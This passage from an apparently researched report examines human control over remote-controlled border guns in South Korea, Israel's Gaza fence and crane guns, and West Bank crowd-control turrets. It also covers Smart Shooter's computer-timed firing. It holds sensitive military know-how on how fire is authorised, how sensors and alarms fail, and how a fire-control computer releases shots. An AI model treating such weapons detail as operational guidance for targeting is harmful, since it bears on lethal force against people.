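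Most of the criticism in South Korea was that the reply came too late. Yang asked whether the army could excuse a slow response in wartime by saying it had another gun available. A more automatic weapon would have made little difference to the second part of the delay, the 12 minutes after 8:01, because software can't fire a gun with a broken firing pin. It could have shortened the first 20 minutes, but the crew spent that time on the steps that make human control valuable: finding out what had hit the wall, working out where it had come from and obtaining an order.

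### Rounds fired by accident

The army's standard practice is to keep the K-6 loaded with a belt of live rounds so that a crew can respond at once, which means a careless mistake can send a bullet towards North Korea. At about six in the morning on 23 April 2025, a soldier at a guard post in Cheorwon accidentally fired a single K-6 round. The Korea Times reported that it passed through a reinforced door, and officials presumed that this had slowed it enough to keep it out of the North. At about five in the afternoon on 28 May, another K-6 fired a single round from a general outpost on the western front. That round flew northwards, and it is not known where it landed. Both accidents happened during weapons inspections, according to *Another Accidental Machine Gun Discharge in Frontline After a Month* (Lee, 2025). Each time, the army immediately broadcast to the North that it had fired by accident,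 and the North did not react.

The remote system was probably not involved in either case. Reports of the two accidents do not mention it, and an inspection suggests that someone was handling the gun directly, though this evidence is indirect because soldiers have to inspect remote guns too. The remote version has had at least one accident. Choi, a reporter for *Stars and Stripes*, writes that a soldier fired four rounds near the border on 28 January 2023 from a KR-6, the remotely operated variant. The exact day is uncertain because Choi misdates two other incidents in the same article. Choi also does not say whether the soldier touched the wrong control or the equipment was faulty.

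In the first half of 2026, the army's 1st Corps, which guards the western front, told its soldiers to leave their K-6s unloaded and keep the ammunition beside the guns, apparently to prevent accidents. The corps commander reportedly made the change without consulting superiors, and the Joint Chiefs said they had not known about it, according to The Korea Times' *Military to inspect front-line Army corps* (2026). When the news came out in late July, the critics again worried about readiness, and the army announced inspections of all five front-line corps.

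An empty gun is a stronger safeguard than a password or a written rule, because somebody has to load it before anyone can fire. But keeping a remote gun empty would also defeat much of its purpose, since a soldier would have to leave cover to fit the ammunition belt. It is not clear whether the order applied to the remote K-6s. The episode also shows how hard it is to find out how a weapon is set up. If the headquarters in charge of the border can go weeks or months without knowing whether its machine guns are loaded, a foreign researcher has little chance of learning which mode a sentry gun is in.

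### What guards did with the alarms

A remote gun is useful only if somebody notices there is something to look at. South Korea has covered its border and coast with cameras and fence sensors for this purpose. The Joint Chiefs investigated four crossings between July 2020 and January 2022 that the guards failed to stop, and this equipment had recorded at least three of them.

In July 2020 a man who had defected to the South swam back to the North from Ganghwa Island, near Incheon. Surveillance cameras recorded him five times and thermal devices twice, according to Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. The guards took him for floating debris. The findings do not mention an alarm, and the military learned of the crossing from North Korean reports eight days later. In November a former gymnast came south over the fence in the east. A sensor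 that should have registered the impact did not go off because of a loose screw, according to BBC's *North Korea defectors*.

On 16 February 2021 a man in a diving suit came ashore on the east coast at about 1:05 in the morning. Over the next 33 minutes coastal cameras recorded him five times and the system sounded the alarm twice, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). Guards acted on neither alarm. According to Connecticut Public's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021), one soldier was adjusting the computer system when an alarm went off and assumed it was an error, and another was on a work call. Shortly after four, cameras along a fence recorded the man three more times, but no alarm sounded. A soldier noticed him on a checkpoint camera at 4:16 but took half an hour to report it up the chain of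 command. Troops caught him at 7:27.

According to Daum News' *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*, the 22nd Infantry Division, whose sector the man landed in, had to guard 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while most divisions on the fence guard 25 to 40 kilometres.

At 6:36 in the evening on 1 January 2022, a man climbed the fence, heading north. The military believes he was the same gymnast. This time the guards did respond to the alarm. Six soldiers went to the spot, found no damage to the fence and reported that nothing was wrong. Three cameras had recorded the man five times, but the server's clock was about four minutes out, so the unit replayed the wrong stretch of footage. The chief of the battalion's control room closed the matter without telling the battalion commander, according to Yang, in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*.

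At 9:17 a thermal camera detected the man inside the DMZ. The battalion commander now assumed he was a North Korean coming south. By the time the mistake was corrected, it was too late to catch him, and he had crossed the line by 10:49. Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* quotes the Joint Chiefs' explanation that the pictures were blurry and that he had crossed behind a guard post, where he was hard to see.

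The official findings therefore record at least three alarms, two in 2021 and one or more in 2022. All were correct, and none led to a capture. One soldier dismissed a correct warning as a fault, which was not an unreasonable guess given how often the border surveillance system broke down. The soldiers who replayed the footage in 2022 trusted a clock that was wrong, which is closer to the usual concern about automation bias, that people will believe a machine too readily.

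False alarms make it very hard to train soldiers out of this. If a sector has one false alarm a day and one real crossing a year, only one alarm in 366 is real, and a soldier who ignores every alarm will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Even if better software removed nine out of ten false alarms, about 36 would remain for each real one. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce the number further, but they might then miss the crossing.

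These cases are a biased sample, because the Joint Chiefs publish inquiries into crossings that went wrong. The system can also work well. In July 2025 surveillance equipment detected a man near a stream inside the DMZ between three and four in the morning, the German broadcaster DW reported. Soldiers kept track of him in thick forest while he lay still for most of the day, approached him after dark and told him who they were when he asked. He had behaved much as an infiltrator would, but the soldiers found out by talking to him that he wasn't one, and they led him out.

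An operator of a remote K-6 relies on the same sort of pictures. Guards watching them mistook a swimmer for debris, and a battalion commander with about an hour and a half to study the case misjudged which way a man was going. These mistakes should lower confidence that a person at a screen can tell who is hostile, even with plenty of time.

### The plan to guard the fence with fewer people

South Korea is short of young men. The number turning 20 each year fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and the defence ministry expects about 120,000 in 2043, according to *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, wants to cut the force guarding the general outposts from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040, subject to trials at each stage. AI would detect anything unusual, and the army would send mobile troops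 to deal with it instead of lining the fence with soldiers, which Ahn called "physically impossible" in remarks quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026).

The army has begun to reorganise for this. The brigades of each front-line division now take turns guarding the fence. According to Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, the army plans to form the first permanent security groups under the 5th and 22nd Divisions on 1 October 2027, and brigades under each corps will follow if the groups work well. A permanent unit should at least be familiar with its cameras and blind spots and know how to set its clocks.

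Some of the technology has been in use since January 2025, when the procurement agency switched on AI image analysis and better thermal cameras at the 22nd Division, which had missed the swimmer. DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) lists false alarms among the faults the upgrade was meant to fix. The agency does not appear to have published how many false alarms remain or how many intruders the software misses, and outsiders would need both figures to judge how well it works.

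Better detection would have helped in some of the earlier cases, such as the swimmer whom guards mistook for debris, but it would have done little on New Year's Day 2022. The army plans for machines to raise the alarm and soldiers to go and look, which is what happened that evening. The alarm was correct, but the soldiers left because an undamaged fence and a badly timed recording persuaded them that nobody was there.

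The army does not seem to have said how many cameras each person will watch. The border is about 250 kilometres long, so the planned cut would reduce the guard from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24, including those off duty or in support jobs. If the number of cameras and the share of soldiers watching them stayed the same, each watcher would have nearly four times as many cameras. But the software is supposed to monitor most of the footage and show people only what it flags as suspicious. A guard in 2040 may therefore see less of the border than one does today, and be less familiar with what an ordinary night looks like.

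The army does not appear to have said who will authorise fire. The closest 송's article comes to an answer is a general statement that machines will take over dull and dangerous work such as surveillance while people concentrate on judgement and command. That suggests a human in the loop, but it describes the armed forces as a whole and sets no rule for the guard posts. Senior officers do sound cautious about machines in the DMZ. After a mine injured three South Koreans there in September 2026, the army chief, General Kim Gyu-ha, proposed sending in robots and drones for dangerous missions. He also warned that one might stray across the line and cause an incident, and wanted thorough testing first (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*).

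Cha used a computer war game to compare two ways of defending the forward posts against a North Korean attack, running each scenario 30 times. The soldiers either stayed at the posts or withdrew, leaving the guns behind and firing them from the rear. With the present guns, defenders on flat ground inflicted about 7 losses for each one they suffered if they stayed and about 18 if they withdrew. In the mountains, withdrawing raised the ratio from about 4 to about 22. Part of this improvement arises simply because soldiers who have left cannot die at the post, and a higher ratio does not mean that the guns would hold the ground.

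Cha acknowledges practical obstacles. The guns would need a dependable link to the rear, which an enemy would try to cut, as Hamas did with Israel's guns on the Gaza fence in 2023. Nobody would be there to reload them or repair a fault. If the post had been unmanned on 3 May 2020, nobody could have attempted the repairs, carried the K-3 across the building or fired a K-6 by hand.

Removing the crews from guard posts would also disrupt the current rule on who may order fire. A post commander may order fire before the battalion commander does, on the assumption that someone at the post knows more about what is happening than anyone further back. If the posts lose their crews, the army will have to abolish this authority, give it to an operator who sees only the camera picture, or program the gun to fire without an order.

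## Israel's remote-controlled guns on the Gaza fence

Israel already fires machine guns from uncrewed border posts, as South Korea is planning to do. The Israeli army began putting these posts along the fence around Gaza in about 2008, and soldiers aimed and fired the guns from control rooms some distance away. The arms company Rafael developed the system and sells it as Sentry Tech. The army calls it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-fires", and English-language newspapers have called it See-Shoot and Spot and Shoot. The army admits that these guns have killed people, but nobody seems to have shown that the South Korean ones have.

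As far as outsiders can tell, a person has approved every shot. It is much harder to say whether needing that approval prevented any shots, because the army has at times treated anyone close to the fence as an enemy.

### An unmanned post and a distant operator

Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005 and wanted to guard the border without exposing its patrols to ambushes and bombs. Shortly before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, then deputy chief of staff, explained that the army would lose its ground inside Gaza and would have to make up for that lost depth with time, which it would gain from pictures sent over a network (quoted in Opall-Rome, 2007, *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*). A lookout who spots someone a kilometre away has about 12 minutes before that person can walk to the fence, and no soldier has to stand there in the meantime.

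StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes each post as an armoured tower about 4.5 metres tall and less than two metres across. A cover hides the gun until an operator opens it. The gun sits on a Samson, a Rafael remote weapon station with its own day and night cameras, and a fibre-optic cable connects it to the control room. Ground sensors, drones and manned aircraft locate possible targets, and operators can switch on a radar in fog. When a sensor finds something, the gun's cameras turn towards it. *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (Shachtman, 2009), a repost of a 2007 article, quotes *Jane's Defence Weekly* as reporting that one control centre could run up to 15 guns and that each gun could cover for a neighbour that broke down.

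The 2007 plans called for a 12.7-millimetre gun, the same calibre as South Korea's K-6, with a range of nearly 1,500 metres. The army also considered adding anti-tank missiles with a range of several kilometres. After the system entered operation, however, Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gave the calibre as 7.62 millimetres, which would mean a lighter gun with a shorter effective range. The army may have used both calibres.

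### From alert to shot

The soldiers who watch the screens are called lookouts, and nearly all of them are women doing their military service. NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* describes a reporter's visit, some time after the 2014 war, to their control room at Nahal Oz, a base within a kilometre of the border. Each lookout had three screens, each with five views in colour, black and white or thermal, and could zoom in on any view. When someone from Gaza came too close to the fence, she marked the spot with a red diamond. The mark set off a siren and appeared on a map visible to everyone in the room, and the information went up the chain of command or out to soldiers in the field.

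A person therefore detected the intruder in the case NPR described, although the sensors could also have done so. The lookout also classifies the intruder. She has one advantage over the software in a sentry gun because each control room watches its own stretch of land, so she can learn who farms which field. Her judgements are still hard for an outsider to check. At a border post near Nahal Oz, a soldier with binoculars told the reporter that the driver of a red tractor was a farmer and that a man sitting in an olive grove with a motorcycle was a member of Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza. The soldier may have recognised the man, but NPR did not report how the soldier identified him.

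An officer then has to authorise fire. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported in 2010 that the women were to identify anyone suspicious who approached the fence and shoot "if authorised by an officer". They fired with a joystick, and microphones on the towers let them hear the shot. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* had just visited a control room, where Bar Keren, a 20-year-old operator, said it was "no simple matter" to pick up something like a PlayStation joystick and kill. *Haaretz* reported that none of the women had failed to shoot a person the army had declared "incriminated", its term for someone marked as a target.

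The lookouts have little authority of their own. *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024) draws on oral-history interviews with dozens of soldiers, commanders and parents, carried out independently of the army. A former control-room officer said her job was to find anything unusual and report it. She could advise and argue, but she did not decide what to do next, and often the battalion and brigade commanders did not either, because the decision was partly political. She was talking about reports in general, not only requests to fire.

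So at least one human was in the loop, and usually two, an operator and an officer. It is unclear from these accounts whether the officer watched the same video as the operator or relied on what she said. The difference is important because an officer who only hears "armed man at the fence" cannot see that the supposed rifle is a hoe, and can do little except trust the operator.

### The "closed loop" of 2007

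The belief that Israel meant to let the guns fire by themselves dates from the first reports. Opall-Rome wrote that the army was creating "automated kill zones" around Gaza. Shachtman wrote that the eventual aim was a "closed-loop" system with "no human intervention required". Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* noted that a human still had to fire the gun "for now".

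The original quotation is much milder. Someone involved in the project told Defense News, the paper Opall-Rome wrote for, that the aim was a "closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system" in which everything would "work together on a single network". This describes equipment that shares data, and an operator could be part of such a loop. Shachtman seems to have read more into the phrase than the speaker meant.

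Opall-Rome reported a plan to relax human control by eventually dropping the requirement that a commander approve each shot. The requirement would stay until the generals trusted the sensors and the young operators had enough training. Dropping it would have been a serious change, leaving a soldier of 19 or 20 to decide alone, but would still have kept a human in the loop.

There is no good public evidence that the army took either step. In 2010 operators still needed an officer's permission. When NPR visited, soldiers in the control room operated both the camera and the gun at the border post. *Hamas Drones Targeted IDF* (Yaron, October 2023) again described the guns as systems that soldiers operated from a control room. Ynet, an Israeli news site, called the Gaza border the world's first "automated border" but explained that its "robotic snipers" depended on pictures relayed to an operations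 room. The computer-timed firing reported from Israeli turrets in the West Bank involves a different system.

The army could have secretly added an automatic mode, since the guns would look the same from outside. But conscripts who serve for about two years operate the guns, and the secret would have been difficult to keep through so many changes of crew.

The closest thing to a claim of automatic fire concerns the Jaguar, which The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021) describes as a six-wheeled robot with a machine gun that the army sent to patrol the fence. An operator normally touches a target on a screen, and the robot keeps its aim on it. But according to the defence reporter Arie Egozie, "pre-programmed scenarios" allow it to fire autonomously "where necessary". A soldier said in an army video that there was always a person in the control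 room to deal with a threat. Both statements could be true if Egozie was describing what the Jaguar can do and the soldier was describing how the army used it.

The robot may have done little. According to The Jerusalem Post, an officer told the Israeli television channel N12 after the 2023 attack that two robots had patrolled the barrier whenever journalists came and had otherwise done nothing. The officer did not name the model.

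### Who could be shot near the fence

Israeli officials have described the rule for opening fire in two ways. In 2007 a senior official said that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence" and that everyone understood the area was off limits, according to Defense Industry Daily. But when the first gun went into service, an officer promised that the army would be able to tell terrorists from innocent civilians and would not "fire needlessly" (Greenberg, *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*). In 2018 Lieutenant Kerem Aviner, an officer of the lookouts, said that the lookout can see "who is dangerous and who isn't" (Zitun, *The IDF Observers Who Monitor the Gaza Border*).

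These two rules require an officer to check different things before approving a shot. If nobody is allowed near the fence, the officer needs to know only where the person is, which the red diamond on the map shows. If the person must also be dangerous, somebody has to work out what he is carrying and what he is doing there, and a second opinion is useful mainly in this case.

The width of the forbidden strip has changed a great deal, and accounts of it do not fully agree. The 1,500 metres in the 2007 plans was the gun's range. Along a 60-kilometre border, a strip that deep would cover about 90 square kilometres, or a quarter of Gaza. The National reported in 2010 that the army enforced an unmarked no-man's-land of up to 300 metres, which would be about five per cent of the territory. According to Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*, an army inquiry found that the zone had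 once been a kilometre wide and that successive ceasefires had cut it to 100 metres by October 2023.

A narrower zone put fewer farmers at risk, but it also shortened the time Ashkenazi had hoped to gain. Someone on foot needs almost four minutes to cross 300 metres but little more than one to cross 100. Lookouts could still follow people further away, but if they were allowed to act only once a person entered the strip, the operator and the officer had roughly a minute to agree on a shot.

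The army has refused to say how many people the guns have killed. The National cited Israeli media for an estimate of "several dozen" by mid-2010, which is plausible but impossible to check. It also reported that the army had admitted killing at least two Palestinians with Sentry Tech in December 2009, several hundred metres inside the fence. It did not say whether they were armed or whether the deaths were investigated. That distance puts them at or beyond the edge of the 300-metre strip that critics had described. Either the soldiers had seen them do something threatening, or the army was prepared to shoot people for being near the fence even outside that strip.

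Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, feared that remote weapons would lead to a "PlayStation mentality to killing". Keren's remark suggests that at least one operator did not find killing easy. Distance may well make soldiers more careful, too. A sentry at the fence may shoot early out of fear, whereas an operator in a distant room is in no danger from a lone figure and can wait for a patrol to go and look. The army's usual justification, that it must protect its soldiers, is therefore weaker for a gun with no soldiers near it.

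NPR's visit offers some evidence of restraint. The lookouts watched farmers leading donkeys and people repairing a damaged house. The soldiers at the border post did not treat the man in the olive grove as a target, although they believed he belonged to Hamas. In a quiet period, then, neither being visible from the fence nor being thought to belong to Hamas was enough to get a person shot. But this is mostly evidence about the rule. Judging whether the officers' approval held back fire would require figures on how often an operator asked to shoot and an officer refused, and the army does not seem to have released any.

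Haninah Levine, whom Shachtman quoted, worried that soldiers would learn to ignore alarms from the Gaza fence. Soldiers on the Lebanese border regularly ignored theirs, even when they knew an attack was coming, because they could fire only if Hezbollah attacked first. The rules around Gaza were more aggressive, but Levine expected Palestinian fighters to send unarmed civilians towards the fence until soldiers disregarded the warnings. Soldiers would kill civilians if they shot at every alarm, but would miss the attack if they ignored the alarms. Levine thought someone had to judge each case separately, which a standing rule about presence discourages.

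### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas opened its attack on southern Israel with rockets and drones at about 6:30 a.m. The army later counted 5,500 attackers, 114 breaches in the border barrier, at least 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to World Israel News' *Internal IDF probe*. On average, there was a breach about every 500 metres, and some 48 attackers came through each one.

The guns were among the first targets. Drones dropped small explosives on the observation towers and remote gun positions, blinding the lookouts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas and Hezbollah's drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security* (2024). C4ISRNET (2023) described two of the videos Hamas published. In one, a quadcopter bombs a communications tower's generators, and in the other, an explosion hits a machine-gun turret. Yaron wrote that a blast appeared to disable one of the remote firing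 towers. The Middle East Institute reported that snipers also shot at cameras and that Hamas jammed communications from the army's headquarters for the area.

Israel Hayom (2025) seems to contradict this, since its source said that Hamas's suicide drones caused no significant damage to the fence defences. But the quadcopters in the videos dropped explosives from above instead of destroying themselves by flying into their targets, as suicide drones do, and they may have done most of the harm.

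It is also uncertain how much the loss of the communications towers affected the guns. The 2007 plans connected the guns by fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming. Either some later guns relied on the towers, or the bombing of the generators mainly cut off radios and cameras.

At least one gun worked for a time. Captain Shir Eilat commanded the lookouts at Nahal Oz, and a lookout told Rotlevy and colleagues that Eilat killed several attackers with Roeh-Yoreh before the system went down completely. The attackers also disabled the equipment in some of the other control rooms. As the lookouts' commander, Eilat may not have needed anyone's permission to fire, though the account does not cover this.

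When the screens failed, the lookouts relied mainly on the radio. In 2025 the army published its inquiry into the fall of the base, and Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* gives the sequence of events. A lookout reported the first group of attackers at 6:31, before they reached the fence. Two minutes later another reported the first explosion. At 6:38 a third saw a new breach about a kilometre from the base. The lookouts tried to ask a nearby outpost to fire mortars at it, but the outpost was under attack and they could not get through. By 6:42 Eilat had worked out where both sides were, and the brigade used this information to send its reserves. The inquiry praised the lookouts' composure. More than 40 attackers broke into the base at 7:08, and at noon the control room was on fire. Of the 53 soldiers who died at Nahal Oz, 16 were lookouts.

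Ynet's minute-by-minute account does not mention the remote guns. The machine guns it says were locked in storage belonged to the base's own watchtowers. None of the published findings seems to give the number of remote guns that failed, or to distinguish those destroyed by drones from those that lost power or their connection. The best evidence therefore comes from Hamas's videos and soldiers' memories. Hamas had reason to publish only its hits, so the videos prove that some guns were hit but not that most were.

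The defences were already weak before the first drone arrived. A second army inquiry, into surveillance, found that Hamas could see the Nahal Oz control room from Gaza and that only three of the area's five observation balloons were working, Israel National News reported. Lookouts had warned of unusual movements near the border, and their reports had reached the division's commanders. As in South Korea, the warnings were correct but were explained away; the commanders did not think the movements were preparations for an attack.

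The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by N12, reported that commanders had asked to replace outdated machine guns with heavier cannon of the kind used on ships, and that the army had refused to save money. It is unclear from the report whether the outdated machine guns were the remote-controlled ones. About 122 million of the roughly five billion shekels for the new barrier, less than three per cent, went on the fence above ground. One officer said the fence was supposed to delay attackers by only 15 minutes. The Defence Ministry replied that the fence had met its specification, which covered infiltration but not a mass assault with explosives, and that its sensors had given early warning.

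Velez-Green had recommended automatic guns for just this kind of attack, in which waves of people come at many points and there are too few operators. An automatic gun could have gone on firing after its control room burned, but not after a drone had destroyed the gun itself. It would also have had trouble when the attackers drove back towards Gaza with captives. Later that morning, helicopter crews held their fire on a Humvee that attackers had stolen from the base, because they suspected it might be carrying kidnapped soldiers. A gun programmed to shoot at whatever crossed the line would have needed some way to detect that a vehicle might be carrying captives.

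### New guns inside Gaza

The fence has not been the army's front line since the ceasefire of October 2025. Israeli troops hold the east of Gaza up to the Yellow Line, which the army marks with painted concrete blocks and has repeatedly moved westwards. By December 2026 the army had finished a trench and an embankment along the southern part of the line, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier*.

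Work on the old fence began again in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* lists stronger gates, flood protection, openings through which troops can move quickly, measures against low-flying drones, and preparations for better intelligence-gathering equipment. The anti-drone measures address one of the failures of 2023. The list does not include new remote guns or automatic fire.

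New guns have appeared on cranes behind the Yellow Line. In June 2026 the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) counted 23 places there where the army had mounted cameras and machine guns on lifting machines, and said that soldiers operated some of them remotely. It is not publicly known whether these are Rafael's stations or whether the lookouts' control rooms run them. There is no sign that the guns choose their own targets. *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) uses "automatic" in its headline, but every machine gun is automatic in that it keeps firing while someone holds the trigger.

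UNICEF said that a gun on a crane had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent, according to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel*. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights described the deaths of two men in Gaza City, in streets exposed to the cranes, but it did not know who had fired, and the shots could have come from ordinary positions nearby. None of these accounts establishes whether the gun was remote-controlled. The Centre says that the cranes can fire as far as the coast. Bullets from a heavy machine gun can travel several kilometres, but an operator cannot aim accurately at that distance, so some of the victims may have been people no operator had seen on camera.

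Soldiers' accounts of their orders are the most direct evidence of what approval to fire now means. In an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some said that they had orders to kill anyone who crossed the line and that they did not always know whom they were shooting at. The army says that it fires on people it believes to be militants who threaten its troops, and that it is working to mark the line more clearly. Some of the dead, including children, seem not to have known where the line was. Between the ceasefire and July, Israeli forces killed more than 1,100 Palestinians, mostly in airstrikes and drone strikes, and militants killed five Israeli soldiers.

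The UN human rights office found that about a third of the Palestinians killed since the truce had been near the line, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Raises Alarm over Israel's Killings of Gazans Near Armistice Line* (2026). The office said that shooting civilians merely for approaching the line would be a war crime. In July its spokesman said the army appeared to fire routinely on people for their "mere presence" near it, according to the United Nations' *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence*. The UN figure covers every kind of weapon, and nobody has published a separate count for remote guns.

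Other soldiers complain of the opposite. In a report by the October Council, a group of families bereaved or otherwise harmed by the 2023 attack, one said his unit could see Hamas members testing the line and had "no authorization to respond". The mother of a lookout in the Gaza sector said permission to fire came "only after a long time", and that the Hamas members then disappeared for hours or days before trying somewhere else, according to Ynet. The Council wants a tougher policy and chose its witnesses accordingly, and the mother was repeating what her daughter had told her. Still, a lookout who has to wait that long for permission is not free to shoot everyone she sees cross.

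Both groups of soldiers may be telling the truth about different units, places or months. If so, requiring subordinates to get approval before firing reduced shooting in 2026 where commanders wanted to avoid a clash. Where the order was to kill anyone who crossed the line, the operator only had to decide which side of it someone was on, and the army had not marked it consistently.

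## Israel's crowd-control turrets in the West Bank

The Israeli army also has remote-controlled turrets overlooking streets and houses in the West Bank. The army says they fire only tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, which are large soft-nosed rounds. The evidence suggests that a soldier picks a target and presses a button, although many headlines presented the turrets as AI guns that shoot by themselves when they became known in the autumn of 2022. Smart Shooter, the company that built the turrets, also makes a rifle sight that delays each shot until a computer predicts a hit. If the turrets work the same way, a computer controls the exact moment of firing after the soldier has chosen whom to shoot.

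### The trial in Hebron and al-Aroub

In late September 2022, *Haaretz* was the first to report that the army had put a turret over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where soldiers and Palestinians often clash. AURDIP reposted the article as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. *Haaretz* believed the turret was the only one in the West Bank, but by 6 October a photographer had photographed two more on a guard tower over the al-Aroub refugee camp. The photograph appeared with an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. Either the army installed those two within about two weeks or *Haaretz* had not known about them.

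Each turret at al-Aroub has a camera and a barrel. Soldiers inside a guard tower fire at selected targets by pressing a button. They are much closer to the people they shoot at than the lookouts on the Gaza fence usually are, and may be able to check the screen against the view from a window.

The army told *Haaretz* that this was a pilot and that it did "not include remote control of live gunfire". After the article came out, the army added that the pilot would use only sponge-tipped bullets. But witnesses at al-Aroub described tear gas, and the army itself soon listed tear gas among the rounds in use there. The promise to use only sponge-tipped bullets may have applied just to Hebron, or the army may have dropped it within weeks.

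The army had also changed its account of an earlier remote-controlled weapon, which sprayed foul-smelling water from the separation wall in Bethlehem. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall*, the army spokesperson's office first said the device could also fire tear gas, but the army later told the Israeli rights group B'Tselem that it could fire only water.

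Smart Shooter's turrets may also have been installed at a third site, in Bethlehem. Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) places them in Hebron and Bethlehem, and Who Profits, a group that campaigns against companies involved in the occupation, gives the Bethlehem location as a watchtower over the Aida refugee camp. Neither source gives a date or quotes a witness, so the evidence for this site is weaker than for the other two.

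### What residents and rights groups report

Residents of al-Aroub told the Associated Press that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the hillside with gas and fired without warning. Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said people had learned not to open their doors or windows. Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described clashes almost every night in which soldiers stormed the camp while the turret fired gas up and down the hill.

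The army defends the turrets mainly on accuracy, saying that they let soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. This makes sense for a sponge-tipped bullet, which a soldier aims at one person, but it doesn't address the complaint about gas, which drifts into the nearest houses however well the soldier aims the canister.

Sponge-tipped bullets can also do serious harm. *Haaretz* noted several bad injuries from them in Israel and the West Bank, and B'Tselem's spokeswoman, Dror Sadot, said they could kill. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said soldiers could lock the turret on to a particular part of a person's body. They could presumably choose the head rather than the legs, and the army does not seem to have said whether the software prevents this.

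Nobody appears to have published a case of a turret injuring a specific person or of a soldier misusing one. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because soldiers on foot fire the same kinds of round in the same clashes, and someone who is hit will often not know where the round came from. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, said residents feared that someone might misuse or hack the weapon and resented being test subjects for Israeli companies.

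Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch objected that such technology removes some of the human judgement needed to police a complex situation (Min, 2022, *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*). Whether that is true of these turrets depends on which judgements the computer takes over.

### How the computer times a shot

Smart Shooter sells its fire-control system under the name SMASH, most often as a sight for an ordinary rifle. Who Profits reports that the Israeli infantry began using it in 2018. The US Army has bought it to shoot down small drones.

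Software searches images from a camera in the sight for possible targets. *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), a patent by one of the company's founders, lists several ways to find them: by outline, by movement against fixed objects such as buildings, or by heat. According to Wasserbly (2023) in the defence publication *Janes*, the sight draws a box around a target, and the shooter presses a switch on the front of the rifle to lock on to it. The software then follows the target as it moves.

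The shooter then holds down the trigger, but the rifle does not fire yet. The computer estimates the distance, the target's speed and the wobble of the barrel, among other things, and predicts whether a shot fired now would hit. To allow for some error, it sets a zone around the aiming point, which Ehrlich calls the "epsilon area". The rifle fires once the predicted aim falls inside this zone. In Soldier Systems' *SIG Range Day 20*, a writer who tried the sight on a carbine found moving targets easy to engage at up to 200 metres.

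The size of the zone matters in a crowd. Under Ehrlich's scheme, the computer can shrink the zone when other people are moving nearby. It can also make the zone 50% larger than the target, in which case it will release shots that may well miss. Mor's claim to Min that "none of the bystanders can be hit" is too strong even for a small zone, because someone can step into the line of fire after the shot, and a sponge-tipped bullet leaves more time for this because it flies much more slowly than a live one.

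The computer can also block a shot. "If you're not on target, you won't be able to fire," Abraham Mazor of Smart Shooter told Asia Times. But Ehrlich says the shooter can override this by pulling the trigger harder or faster than usual, which makes the rifle fire at once, like any other.

### Whether letting go cancels the shot

An ordinary rifle fires almost immediately when the shooter pulls the trigger, but Smart Shooter's sight delays the shot. The rifle cannot fire until the shooter consents by pulling the trigger. During the delay that follows, there is still a human in the loop, but the shooter has only a veto, because the rifle will fire unless the shooter withdraws consent.

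After a soldier pulls the trigger, the computer waits until a hit is likely, without checking whether there is still a reason to shoot. Suppose the soldier locks on to someone running with a stone, then pulls the trigger. If the runner stops, drops the stone and raises both hands, they become easier to hit, and the computer may release the shot sooner.

On a rifle, letting go of the trigger should cancel the shot. *Firearm trigger control device* (2025), a patent that cites Ehrlich's as an example of a compatible aiming system, describes a pin that stops the trigger just short of the firing point. When the computer predicts a hit, a small motor turns a cam that lets the pin slide back, and the pressure of the shooter's finger moves the trigger the rest of the way. If the shooter has let go, nothing pushes the trigger and the rifle does not fire. The patent does not state this explicitly,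 but it follows from the mechanism. In Ehrlich's patent, the computer similarly allows or blocks fire when the shooter presses the trigger.

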